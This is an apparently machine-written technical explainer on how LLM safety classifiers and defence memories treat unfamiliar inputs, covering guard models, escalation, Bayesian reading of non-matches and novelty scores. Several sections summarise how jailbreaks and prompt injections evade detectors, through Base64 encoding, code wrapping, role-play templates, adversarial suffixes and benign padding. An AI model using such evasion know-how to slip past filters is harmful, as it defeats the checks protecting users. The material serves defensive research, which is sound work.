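# Inputs that match no known pattern: detecting and handling them in AI safety classifiers and defence memories

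## How safety filters recognise threats, and what they do when nothing matches

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Its developers train it to decline certain requests, such as requests for help building weapons, but people keep finding ways around this training. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse. Making models resistant to jailbreaks has proved very hard, so developers also run safety filters, which are separate programs that read the model's inputs and outputs and block whatever looks dangerous.

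These filters recognise threats by comparing inputs with past attacks. Some are trained on earlier attacks, while others search a store of them. Both kinds work best when a new attack resembles an old one, which gives attackers a strong reason to make theirs different. When an input resembles nothing in the training data or the store, the system must still do something with it, and what it does may be an unintended result of how somebody wrote the rule for matches.

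### One question's path through the filters

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Before the main model reads the question, an input filter might score it 0.3 on a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). The operator has set the alarm threshold at 0.8, so the question goes on to the main model. The model writes its answer a few characters at a time, while an output filter checks what has been written so far. The user sees the whole answer if it is a list of warnings, but the output filter should cut it off partway if it turns into instructions for producing a toxic gas.

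Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its earlier filters on this plan. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that an output filter that reads only the answer can miss harmful content in coded language, because the code makes sense only next to the question. They tried a single "exchange classifier" instead, which reads the question first and then the answer together with the question. It used about 50% more compute than the older pair, so they put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it. This first classifier refuses nothing and sends suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. Sending an input to a slower or stronger check instead of deciding at once is called escalation. In one version, about 10% of traffic was escalated. The final production version flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial run, compared with the 0.38%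 that the earlier generation had refused.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which documents a filter with openly available weights, describes much the same stages. A small model checks incoming traffic, and borderline or high-risk prompts go to a larger model or a person.

### Learned boundaries and stored cases

The filters in that example are guard models, which are classifiers, separate from the main model, that label inputs or outputs safe or unsafe. Developers build one from examples that people or other models have labelled. Training adjusts the guard model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly agree with those labels. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained theirs on 85,164 labelled conversations, and it outputs a probability that a conversation is unsafe. HaloGuard writes its label as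 text, which it learned to predict the way a language model learns to predict the next word. Neither filter uses the examples again after training. Each applies the boundary it learned between safe and unsafe, and every possible input falls on one side or the other, including inputs unlike any of the training examples.

A defence memory is a store of past attacks, benign examples or rules that the system searches for each new input, and it can grow without retraining. An attacker could defeat a search for exact wording by changing one word, so a model first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, in such a way that similar texts have embeddings that are close together. Systems often measure closeness by cosine similarity, which treats two embeddings as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right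 angles. The system computes the embedding of the new input, retrieves the few stored cases with the highest similarity, and checks their labels.

Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025) built a memory along these lines in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*. They use the main model's internal activations as the embedding and keep attacks and benign prompts in separate banks. For each new prompt, they average the nearest attacks and the nearest benign prompts separately, then assign the label of the closer average.

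What such a comparison can catch depends on which examples are in the store. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested a detector that compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half of them benign and half malicious. On the model Llama-3, it caught 0.2% of one family of jailbreaks. The researchers then replaced 200 of the malicious references with prompts built like those jailbreaks and reset the threshold to the same false-alarm target, and the detector caught 100% of the same family. The swap had increased the detector's coverage, the share of real attacks that resemble something the defence has learned or stored.

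### Counting the mistakes

A filter can err by letting a harmful input through or by blocking a harmless one. The table gives invented figures for 10,000 inputs, 100 of them harmful. It also separates in-distribution inputs, which resemble the data a system was built on, from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which do not.

| Inputs | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful, in-distribution | 72 | 8 | 80 |
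| Harmful, OOD | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Benign, in-distribution | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |
| Benign, OOD | 54 | 846 | 900 |

The defence lets through 22 harmful inputs, which are called false negatives. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful inputs that get past the defence, is therefore 22%. The false positive rate, the share of benign inputs that the filter flags, is about 1.5% (144 out of 9,900). Both rates differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The ASR is 10% for familiar attacks and 70% for unfamiliar ones, so someone who tested the filter only on familiar attacks would report an ASR of 10%.

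An operator can block a flagged request or escalate it. If the operator blocks everything the filter flags, 144 harmless requests go unanswered. Blocking benign requests, often because they resemble attacks, is called over-refusal. If the operator only escalates flagged requests, most users who sent harmless ones may notice nothing worse than a delay.

Attack success rates (ASR) from different papers may not be comparable, because researchers count different things as success. Tehabsim and colleagues count whether a detector flagged an attack prompt, and they say that this differs from harm prevented. When they checked 40 answers that an automated grader had marked as harmful, only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm. Cunningham and colleagues grade the answer, and count it as harmful if it earns at least half the rubric score of an answer from a model without safeguards. A jailbreak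 that gets past the filter but produces a useless answer therefore counts as a success only under Tehabsim and colleagues' measure.

### Three results and two labels

A search of a defence memory can find that an input resembles a stored attack, stored benign use, or neither. In an invented example, an input that scores 0.91 for similarity to the nearest attacks and 0.40 for similarity to the nearest benign prompts looks like an attack. An input that scores 0.35 and 0.88 looks benign, and one that scores 0.12 and 0.14 looks like nothing in the store.

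Leng and colleagues' rule compares the two scores and returns the label of the larger, so it labels this last input "benign", just as it does the one that scored 0.88. If the two scores were swapped, it would return "jailbreak", so a gap of 0.02 between two very poor matches decides the label. Any rule with only two labels has this problem, because it must assign one of them even to an input that resembles neither category.

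After the lookup, their full system has one model draft a reply and another assess it, and the assessment can overturn the label. Leng and colleagues added this stage partly because new jailbreaks often produce internal activations close to those of benign prompts. A third label would not solve this separate problem, because an attack that looks like ordinary use closely matches benign cases.

Many filters compare each input with attacks they have stored or learned, and report only whether one matched. A non-match means that the input did not resemble any of these attacks closely enough to raise an alarm. The filter gives this same result for inputs that clearly resemble benign use and for inputs that resemble nothing known.

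### Default-allow and default-deny

Every filter has a policy for inputs that match no known pattern, even if nobody wrote it down. A default-allow system lets through everything that raises no alarm, while a default-deny system blocks everything it cannot identify as acceptable.

TrueFoundry's *Google Model Armor* documents a default-allow gateway that sends content to Google's screening service. The gateway blocks content when the service returns "MATCH_FOUND" and allows the request when the service detects no violation. Under default-deny, a bank's assistant, for example, would answer only questions resembling an approved list about accounts and cards. It would reject new kinds of attack, but also questions from customers with unusual problems. Default-deny suits a narrow service but works poorly for a general assistant, whose users may ask about anything.

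Escalation offers a way between the two. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) presents GuardChain, a chain of filters in which each stage can block, allow or escalate an input. GuardChain's middle stage escalates prompts that it cannot confidently resolve. Anthropic's first stage escalates what looks suspicious, and HaloGuard's design escalates what is borderline or high-risk. None of these rules escalates an input for being unfamiliar, so an input unlike anything in the training data would get no second look if it happened to receive a confidently safe score.

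### Older versions of the problem

Computer security faced the same problem long before chatbots. Most virus detection programs of the early 1990s relied on signature detection, scanning for specific patterns that their makers already knew when they shipped the software. In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994) argued that this leaves systems open to novel attacks. They proposed a form of anomaly detection modelled on the immune system, which learns what the protected data ("self") looks like and flags any departure from it.

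In their worked example, the protected data is a string of 32 bits, cut into eight pieces of four. The program generates random four-bit strings and discards any that match a piece of the protected data. The remaining strings, including 0111, become detectors. If a virus later changes the piece 0011 into 0111, the altered piece matches a detector and sets off the alarm, even if nobody has seen that virus before. Longer strings almost never match exactly, so the real method counts two strings as a match if they agree on a run of neighbouring positions. The alarm shows only that the data has changed, not that the change is harmful. The method works best on data that stays fairly stable, which is usually true of program files but not of what people type into a chatbot.

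Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson described this difficulty in *Outside the Closed World*, a 2010 paper on detecting intrusions in computer networks. They argued that machine learning is much better at finding things similar to past examples than at finding things unlike them, which anomaly detection requires. A system that learns normal traffic and treats everything else as an attack relies on the closed-world assumption, which is that the examples of a class cover it completely. Real network traffic is too varied for that. The operator of a default-allow filter makes the same assumption about attacks whenever they read "no known attack matched" as "no attack".

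In computer vision, *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) formalised the problem by contrasting closed-set recognition, where every class seen in use was present in training, with open-set recognition, where new classes can appear. In their example, a classifier learns to separate dogs from frogs and birds by drawing a plane between them. It then labels everything on the dog side "dog", however far it lies from any dog in the training data, so it labels a raccoon "dog" too. They required that "unknown" be a valid answer. They also penalised what they called open space risk, roughly the share of the region labelled "dog" that lies far from any known dog. Their own classifier adds a second, parallel plane and labels only the region between the two "dog". Bendale and Boult (2016) extended the argument to deep neural networks, which must choose among the classes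 they were trained on and so can assign a meaningless image to one of them with high confidence.

### Novel, harmful and uncertain

Classifiers can be highly confident about nonsense, so having them abstain when a score falls near the middle does not reliably catch unknown inputs. *Learning and the Unknown*, a 2019 survey, states that "uncertain is not unknown" and that unknown inputs need not appear uncertain to the system. Novelty, harm and uncertainty can each occur without the others, because novelty depends on how an input relates to the data behind a particular defence, harm on what the input would cause in the world, and uncertainty only on the classifier's score.

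To test the effect of novelty alone, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, which made them unlike the training data. The guard model flagged none of them. The researchers then added a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how far a conversation's internal representation lies from the known data, and the combination flagged 98.4%. Including just 20 Swahili examples in the detector's data cut this to 7.6%, because the conversations were no longer novel.

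Harmful inputs are easy to catch when they are neither new nor ambiguous, such as an old jailbreak copied from a forum when the training data contains dozens like it. Feng and colleagues' guard model caught 90.8% of harmful conversations of the kind it had trained on.

Uncertainty alone is just as common. Suppose a worried parent asks how many paracetamol tablets would be dangerous for a small child. Questions like this are common, yet a guard model could reasonably score it near 0.5, because someone who meant harm might use almost the same words. Collecting more such questions would not help much, since the harmless and harmful ones would still look alike.

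Harmful inputs of a new kind are especially dangerous when a filter scores them as safe. One test set in Feng and colleagues' benchmark contains conversations in which the assistant writes insecure code, a type of failure absent from the training data. The guard model caught 0.0% of these conversations when its threshold was set to flag 1% of familiar, safe ones. Sending everything above that threshold to a stronger check instead of blocking it would not have helped, because practically none of the insecure code scored that high. Adding the Mahalanobis detector, which is designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, raised the detection rate only to 1.8%.

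## What a missing match says about the risk of an input

When a filter raises no alarm, its operator learns something about the input, though often less than it seems. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the amount. It is simplest to use with odds. If 1 input in 1,000 is harmful, the odds of harm are 1 to 999. To find the odds after a non-match, multiply them by the likelihood ratio:

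likelihood ratio = share of harmful inputs that raise no alarm ÷ share of benign inputs that raise no alarm

A non-match lowers the risk of an input only to the extent that the filter would probably have matched it had it been harmful. If a filter misses 5% of attacks and passes 99% of benign inputs, a non-match multiplies the odds of harm by 0.05 ÷ 0.99, or about a twentieth. If the filter instead misses 99% of attacks, the ratio is 1 and a non-match leaves the odds unchanged.

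A filter's alarms can be good evidence even when its non-matches are not. For example, if a filter catches 12% of some kind of attack and flags 1% of benign inputs, an alarm multiplies the odds of that attack by 12 (0.12 ÷ 0.01), while a non-match multiplies them by 0.89 (0.88 ÷ 0.99), which hardly changes them.

Philosophers have argued over the same problem under the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". In a 2009 paper, Elliott Sober used the likelihood ratio to measure the strength of the evidence when nobody finds a fossil intermediate between two species. The missing fossil counts against a common ancestor only to the extent that finding one was more likely if the species shared an ancestor than if they didn't. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that scientists who study the distant past draw conclusions from missing evidence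 even where they had little hope of finding any. Brewer defends the practice because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. The objection matters less for known attacks, since an operator can measure how often the filter catches them. Nobody can measure that for an unseen attack, so a non-match is then at most a reason to look further.

### A million inputs

In an illustrative case, a service receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. Of the harmful inputs, 900 are attacks of known types, which the filter catches 95% of the time, and 100 are novel attacks, which it catches 12% of the time. The filter's false positive rate is 1%.

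| | Known attacks | Novel attacks | Benign inputs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sent | 900 | 100 | 999,000 |
| Flagged | 855 | 12 | 9,990 |
| Passed | 45 | 88 | 989,010 |

In total, 133 attacks get through, and the risk that an input is harmful falls from 0.1% before the check to about 0.013% after a non-match. Nearly all of this reduction comes from catching known attacks. After a non-match, the odds that an input is a known attack fall by about 95%, while the odds that it is a novel attack fall by only about 11%. Novel attacks make up 10% of the attacks sent and 66% of those that get through.

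Changing the mix of attacks, with everything else fixed, shows how much the value of a non-match depends on coverage.

| Share of attacks that are of known types | Attacks that get through | Risk after a non-match |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 50 | 0.005% |
| 90% | 133 | 0.013% |
| 50% | 465 | 0.047% |
| 10% | 797 | 0.081% |
| 0% | 880 | 0.089% |

A non-match is good evidence that an input is not an attack when the filter's coverage is high. When coverage is low, the risk stays close to the 0.1% it was before the filter ran.

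An operator could easily miss the difference, because almost all inputs that pass are benign in every row. The share is 99.99% in the 90% row and still 99.92% in the 10% row. Since 99.9% of the inputs were benign before any were checked, these high figures mostly reflect how rare attacks are rather than how well the filter works.

### Why attackers move to what the filter does not know

The mix of attacks changes because attackers choose what to send. In the example, someone using known attacks needs 20 attempts on average to get one past the filter, while someone using novel attacks needs 1.1. Novel attacks are therefore the better choice unless each one takes more than 17 times as much effort to send. Inventing a new jailbreak may well take that much effort, but only one person has to invent it, and everyone else can copy it. The mix will shift toward novel attacks even if attackers do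 not understand the filter, as long as they drop whatever fails and repeat whatever works.

If the mix of attacks shifts to 900 novel and 100 known while the filter stays the same, 797 get through, six times as many as before. A non-match then lowers the risk only to about 0.08%.

The operator may not notice the shift. True alarms fall from 867 to 203, but the 9,990 false alarms continue, so the total falls by only about 6%. An operator who does notice the drop may think most of the attackers have given up. The log of caught attacks is also a biased sample. Before the shift, novel attacks are 10% of the attacks sent but only 1.4% of those the filter catches, so an operator who estimated coverage from the log would greatly overestimate it. An audit of inputs that raised no alarm would give a fairer estimate.

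A small change can make a known attack unfamiliar to a filter. Tehabsim and colleagues put 850 different harmful requests into the format of a published attack that adds a string of text, called a suffix, to the end of the prompt. On the model Llama-3, their detector caught 0.7% of these prompts, but it caught 96.9% when they removed the suffixes and changed nothing else. They had not re-optimised the suffixes for the new requests, so some of the prompts might have failed against the model.

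Changing an attack to evade a filter can also weaken the attack. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) measured this for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document, email or web page that the model will read. The 86-million-parameter version of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, one of the detectors tested, missed 59% of 91 injections in their original form and 99% after Biswas adapted them to evade it. However, 38.5% of the originals worked on a model with no other defence, and only 15.4% of the adapted versions did. Attackers who adapt therefore lose some of their attacks, which slows the shift to adapted attacks but doesn't stop it. A more determined attacker would probably lose fewer attacks than this single automated method did.

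### What a non-match is worth on real detectors

The 12% in the example comes from a small test of LlamaGuard-8B, Meta's guard model. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) rewrote each of 100 unsafe plain-language requests in three ways to make 300 jailbreak prompts. One version used Base64, a standard encoding of text as letters and digits. Another placed the request inside program code, and the third used a template that has the model play a character and assemble the request from pieces.

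LlamaGuard detected 72% of the plain requests, 50% of the template versions, 20% of the code versions and 12% of the Base64 versions. The underlying requests were the same throughout, so the drop must come from the change of form. The percentages are rough because there were only 100 prompts of each kind, and the true rate for Base64 could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 20%.

The test included no benign prompts, so it gives no false positive rate or likelihood ratio. If LlamaGuard flagged 1% of benign inputs, the ratio would be 0.28 for the plain requests and 0.89 for the Base64-encoded ones. If it flagged 12% of harmless Base64 text, the ratio for Base64 would be 1.

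Tehabsim and colleagues did measure false alarms. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of real users' harmless prompts, their detector on Llama-3 flagged 3.2%. It caught 95.6% of the attacks from AutoDAN, a method that evolves jailbreak templates automatically, which gives a non-match a ratio of 0.05. It caught only 0.2% of the published suffix attacks, which gives a ratio of 1.03. A non-match made a suffix attack very slightly more likely, because the detector flagged harmless prompts more often than it flagged these attacks.

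They also tested a stricter setting, meant to flag only 1% of harmless prompts. At that setting, none of the four detectors that read a model's internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks, averaged over twelve families. Even with the best of them, a non-match leaves the odds of an average attack at about 59% of what they were before the check. The attacks were published ones on older chat models, and nobody had adapted them to the detectors.

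Biswas tested three released detectors, one from the company ProtectAI and two versions of Prompt-Guard-2. For each, he set the threshold that flagged 1% of the benign prompts in a standard benchmark, then kept it fixed while he changed the type of input. His miss rates and false alarm rates give these likelihood ratios for a non-match:

| Detector | Jailbreak prompts | Injections with harmful content | Injections that only change the task |
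|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.14 | 1.08 | 1.15 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The attacks in the first column are close to what the detectors' makers built them to catch, so a non-match there is strong evidence that the input is not an attack. When the 86M detector passes a jailbreak-style prompt, the odds of an attack fall to about a hundredth of their earlier value. In the last column, the injected instruction gives the model a different task, such as answering in another language, and contains no harmful wording. A non-match from any of the three detectors is almost no evidence of safety here. ProtectAI-v2 flagged about 31% of these injections and 40% of the harmless documents, so documents that passed were slightly more likely to contain an attack than documents in general.

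These ratios come from 60 injections with harmful content and 150 that change the task, all placed in documents from a single benchmark. The study also ran the injections against two open models to check whether the misses mattered. About four in ten worked, and those that a detector missed worked about as often as those it caught.

A detector can miss most attacks at its threshold and still tend to score them higher than harmless inputs. Biswas also asked a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, to judge the same inputs. At its fixed threshold it missed 80.5% of the task-changing injections, so a non-match had a ratio of about 0.81. But it scored a randomly chosen injection higher than a randomly chosen harmless document 91% of the time, so its scores contained useful information that was lost at that threshold. For ProtectAI-v2 the same figure was 42%, which is worse than chance, and no choice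 of threshold would have fixed that.

Adding more filters helps if they miss different attacks. Two independent filters with ratios of 0.5 each would together give 0.25. Tehabsim and colleagues found such a pair in their suffix attacks. A simple check for text that a language model predicts poorly caught every suffix attack on Llama-3, though it averaged only 23% over all twelve families. It isn't safe to assume that filters will miss different attacks, because the three injection detectors, from two companies, all let most task-changing injections through. If they let through the same ones, three non-matches lower the estimated risk little more than one does.

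### How a classifier becomes confident that an attack is safe

A missed attack need not look like a close call. Many classifiers output two raw scores, one for "safe" and one for "unsafe", and convert them into probabilities with a function called softmax. With two labels, the probability of "unsafe" depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(unsafe) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(safe score − unsafe score))

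Suppose an odd input fits both labels badly, with a score of −10 for "safe" and −15 for "unsafe". The difference is 5, so the classifier assigns a 0.7% probability to "unsafe". An input with scores of 10 and 5 would get the same probability.

Distance can make this worse. If the classifier separates its labels with a flat boundary, the difference between the two scores grows in proportion to the input's distance from that boundary. An input whose "safe" score is 2 higher than its "unsafe" score gets a 12% probability of "unsafe". An input three times as far out on the same side has a difference of 6 and gets 0.2%, even if no training example lies anywhere near it. A harmless unfamiliar input could just as well land far out on the other side, and the classifier would then be equally confident that it was an attack.

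Classifiers that count words can be falsely confident for a simpler reason. Many use TF-IDF, which turns a text into a list of numbers, one for each word or short phrase in a fixed vocabulary, and gives more weight to rarer ones. Words that never occurred in training have little or no effect on the result.

Suppose a classifier starts every text at a score of −3, adds 4 if the text contains "pretend" and adds 3 if it contains "unrestricted". A familiar jailbreak with both words scores 4, which converts to a 98% probability of "unsafe". A new attack whose telltale words are all missing from the classifier's vocabulary stays at −3, which converts to 5%. This is the starting value, which is low because most training texts without "pretend" or "unrestricted" were benign. The classifier found no sign that this text was safe, so the 5% looks like a measured probability but rests on a weak inference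 from the missing match, which training built into the classifier.

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* tested how well five such classifiers handle new attacks. All five can run without a graphics processor, and they were trained mainly on TF-IDF features. In one test, the training and test prompts came from the same nine collections. In another, the classifiers were trained on four collections and tested on the other five. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, caught 95.9% of attacks in the first test and 26.0% in the second. Its non-matches had a likelihood ratio of 0.04 in the first test. In the second, non-matches from LightGBM combined with a simple pattern filter had a ratio of 0.74.

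The paper reports that 2,307 of the 3,196 unfamiliar attacks (72.2%) received high-confidence benign predictions. That figure appears to be too high, because the paper's tables give 2,307 as the number of all attacks that the pattern filter and LightGBM missed. A third stage, which receives only the prompts that LightGBM is unsure about, recovered 397 of them, so at most 1,910 attacks (59.8%) can have been confident misses. "Confident" is also a loose term here, since it covers any score below 0.35.

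The second test has other weaknesses. It contained 3,196 malicious prompts and only 100 benign ones, all from one collection, so its false positive rates are imprecise. The imbalance also distorts the paper's main measure, F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A classifier that labelled everything malicious would score 0.985. Meta's older PromptGuard-86M scored 0.984 even though it flagged all 100 benign prompts. The paper's best performer on this test, a small neural network called Mamba-130M, flagged 42 of them and scored 0.981. In addition, one of the five unseen collections, AdvBench, consists of plain harmful requests, so part of the drop probably came from prompts that lacked the jailbreak phrases the classifiers had learned to detect.

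In Biswas's results, neural detectors that do not rely on word counts were much more confident. The attacks they missed had average scores of roughly 0.001 to 0.007. As he points out, his thresholds lay between 0.004 and 0.028, so any missed attack had to have a low score. That problem does not affect the averages over *all* the task-changing injections, caught or missed, which were about 0.003 for the 86M version of Prompt-Guard-2 and 0.005 for the 22M version. With a threshold of 0.5, nearly all of these attacks would still have got through, with scores far below the threshold.

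Ordinary text around an attack can produce the same false confidence. ProtectAI-v2 gave a set of harmlessly worded injected instructions an average score of 0.523 on their own and 0.070 inside a document. To test whether length was the cause, Biswas surrounded the instructions with 600 characters of either coherent text or meaningless padding. The average score was 0.007 with the coherent text and 0.600 with the padding. An input can therefore contain an unfamiliar attack and still look mostly like everyday use.

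An operator can better judge the risk of a non-match by separating inputs that are unfamiliar as a whole from familiar ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 inputs, 8 of the 8,918 familiar inputs that passed the filter were harmful (0.09%), compared with 14 of the 860 unfamiliar ones (1.6%), a rate about 18 times as high. To separate the two groups, the operator also has to measure how far each input lies from the data the filter was built on.

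## Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

A novelty score measures how far an input lies from a defence's known data. An operator compares it with a threshold, as with a harm score, but a high value means only that the input is unusual. Some novelty scores use the output of the operator's existing classifier, and others use the input's embedding or wording. In every formula below, a higher value means a less familiar input.

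### Scores from a classifier's output

The oldest of these scores for neural networks uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability the classifier assigns to its preferred label:

novelty = 1 − max P(label | x)

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) traces this measure to a 2016 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel, who offered it as a simple baseline. It treats uncertain inputs as unknown. The odd input from the earlier example, with raw scores of −10 for "safe" and −15 for "unsafe", gets a novelty of 0.007. A parent's everyday question about paracetamol could get 0.5, the highest value possible with two labels.

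Li and colleagues found the same confusion in image classifiers. Photographs that show several objects are hard to label but familiar, and scores of this kind separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

The energy score uses the raw scores before softmax turns them into probabilities:

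energy(x) = −T × log Σ exp(z_c ÷ T)

Here z_c is the raw score for label c, and T is the temperature, a setting that is often 1. Raw scores of −10 and −15 give an energy of 9.99, while scores of 10 and 5 give −10.01, although softmax gives both pairs the same probabilities. The energy score still depends on what the classifier learned. If an input lies far on the "safe" side of a flat boundary, its "safe" score can be very high, and its energy falls as it moves further from anything in the training data.

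Li and colleagues tested both scores and two similar ones on 14 image classifiers, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed.

An operator can instead train several classifiers separately on the same data, which together form an ensemble. They should agree near the training examples, where the labels constrain them, and may differ elsewhere. One measure of disagreement is the variance of their M probabilities around the average p̄:

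disagreement = (1 ÷ M) × Σ (p_m − p̄)²

Two classifiers that give "unsafe" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 have the same average as two that both give 0.5, but the variance is 0.20 for the first pair and 0 for the second. Another measure of disagreement uses entropy, H, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It subtracts the classifiers' average entropy from the entropy of their average prediction, H(p̄) − mean H(p_m), and gives 0.71 bits for the first pair and 0 for the second.

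Classifiers trained on the same examples can also make the same mistakes, and an attack that fools all of them produces no disagreement. Collecting more data may not help. Li and colleagues trained a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks that, like an ensemble, represents many possible versions of itself. With more training data, the versions became more alike and the classifier got worse at detecting images of other things. The extra data had settled how to tell a dog from a truck, but it did not make other kinds of image any less likely to appear.

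### Distances between embeddings

A defence memory already contains embeddings of known inputs, so the operator can measure the distance to them directly. The usual choice is the distance to the k-th nearest stored example:

novelty = ‖e(x) − e(k-th nearest example)‖

Here e(x) is the input's embedding. Using the fifth or tenth neighbour rather than the first prevents one stray entry from making an odd input look familiar. If every embedding has length 1, the squared distance equals 2 × (1 − cosine similarity). A stored prompt with a similarity of 0.88 is then 0.49 away, and one with a similarity of 0.14 is 1.31 away.

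This score makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but it treats a given distance the same way everywhere. Harmless requests for poems may lie far apart because poems can be about anything, while questions about bank cards lie close together. A distance that is ordinary among poem requests could therefore be a warning sign among bank card questions.

Mahalanobis distance adjusts for how the known data spreads out. It needs the mean μ of the known embeddings and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together:

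d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Suppose each text has just two features. Both average 0 over the known data, each has a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4, so they tend to rise and fall together. To invert the matrix, swap the two diagonal entries, change the signs of the other two, and divide everything by the determinant, which is 5 × 5 − 4 × 4 = 9:

Σ = [5, 4; 4, 5]  Σ⁻¹ = (1 ÷ 9) × [5, −4; −4, 5]

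For a text with features (a, b), the squared distance is (5a² − 8ab + 5b²) ÷ 9.

| Text | Euclidean distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance from the mean |
|---|---:|---:|
| A = (3, 3) | √18 = 4.24 | √(18 ÷ 9) = 1.41 |
| B = (2, −2) | √8 = 2.83 | √(72 ÷ 9) = 2.83 |

Text A is farther from the average than text B by Euclidean distance, but B is twice as far as A by Mahalanobis distance, because B's features deviate from the average in opposite directions, which is rare in the known data. Checking one feature at a time would miss B, since each of its features is within one standard deviation (2.24) of the average.

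The formula treats the known data as a single cluster. If the data forms two, an input in the empty space between them can lie close to the overall mean and look familiar. Mahalanobis distance also depends on which features the model has learned. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The classifier could tell cats from trucks without learning the features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the AUROC for detecting the dogs was 0.537. Feng and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector may have failed for a similar reason when it flagged harmless Swahili but missed insecure code.

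### Scores from the text, and models of benign text

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), it is:

perplexity = exp( −(1 ÷ n) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens) )

If the model gives every token in a prompt a probability of 1 in 10, the prompt's perplexity is 10. If an attacker adds a meaningless suffix of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, to a 40-token prompt of this kind, the perplexity rises to 100. If the original prompt is 400 tokens long, the same suffix raises the perplexity only to 13.9. An operator can avoid this dilution by scoring short stretches of the text separately.

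Perplexity checks cannot detect an attack written in fluent prose, which explains why the one Tehabsim and colleagues ran did much better on suffix attacks than on most other attack families. They can also raise false alarms on program code, unusual names and languages the model handles poorly.

One-class models learn what benign text looks like and need no attacks at all. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the benign embeddings, with a setting that limits the share of training examples it may leave outside. In a common version, the score falls as the input gets closer to the examples x_i that define the boundary:

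novelty = ρ − Σ α_i × exp(−γ ‖e(x) − e(x_i)‖²)

Training sets the weights α_i and the offset ρ, while γ controls how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. Another option is a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the benign data as several bell-shaped clouds, each with its own weight π_j, mean and covariance:

novelty = −log Σ π_j × N(e(x); μ_j, Σ_j)

With a single cloud, this ranks inputs in the same order as Mahalanobis distance. Both models miss attacks that resemble the benign examples and flag harmless inputs of kinds the operator forgot to collect.

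The scores differ in what an operator needs to have and in the computing they add.

| Score | What it needs | Extra work for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | A trained classifier | Almost none |
| Energy | The classifier's raw scores | Almost none |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several trained classifiers | A run of each classifier |
| Distance to the k-th neighbour | An embedding model and stored examples | One embedding and a search |
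| Mahalanobis distance | An embedding model or classifier, a mean and a covariance matrix | One embedding and a small calculation |
| Perplexity | A language model that gives token probabilities | A run of the language model |
| One-class model | An embedding model and benign examples | One embedding and a small calculation |

### AdaptiveGuard's detector

Yang and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance in AdaptiveGuard, a guard model built to detect new jailbreaks and then learn from them. They trained GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters, to label prompts as safe or unsafe. The training data contained 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts, all shorter than 100 characters.

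The detector averages GPT-2's internal features over the tokens of a prompt, using the second-to-last layer. It then computes the distance to the mean of the safe training prompts and to the mean of the unsafe ones, with one covariance matrix for both, and keeps the smaller:

novelty = min(d_safe, d_unsafe)

A plain harmful request should lie near the unsafe mean, so the detector treats it as familiar and leaves it to the classifier. The 99th percentile, the distance that only 1% of training prompts exceed, worked best of the three thresholds tested.

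The test used 1,050 jailbreak prompts, 105 from each of ten methods, and 954 plain prompts that counted as in-distribution, 640 of them unsafe. The paper reports that the detector flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks (its recall) and that 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks (its precision). The paper also says that the detector correctly identified 992 of the jailbreaks, which would be 94.5%. On the same model, Mahalanobis distance had a better balance of precision and recall than energy, ensemble disagreement or a likelihood ratio, which compares a prompt's probability under the model with its probability under a background model.

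These figures imply about 33 false alarms, or 3.5% of the plain prompts, compared with the 1% that the threshold allowed on the training data. The precision is high partly because more than half of the test prompts were jailbreaks. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, fewer than 3% of the prompts the same detector flagged would be jailbreaks.

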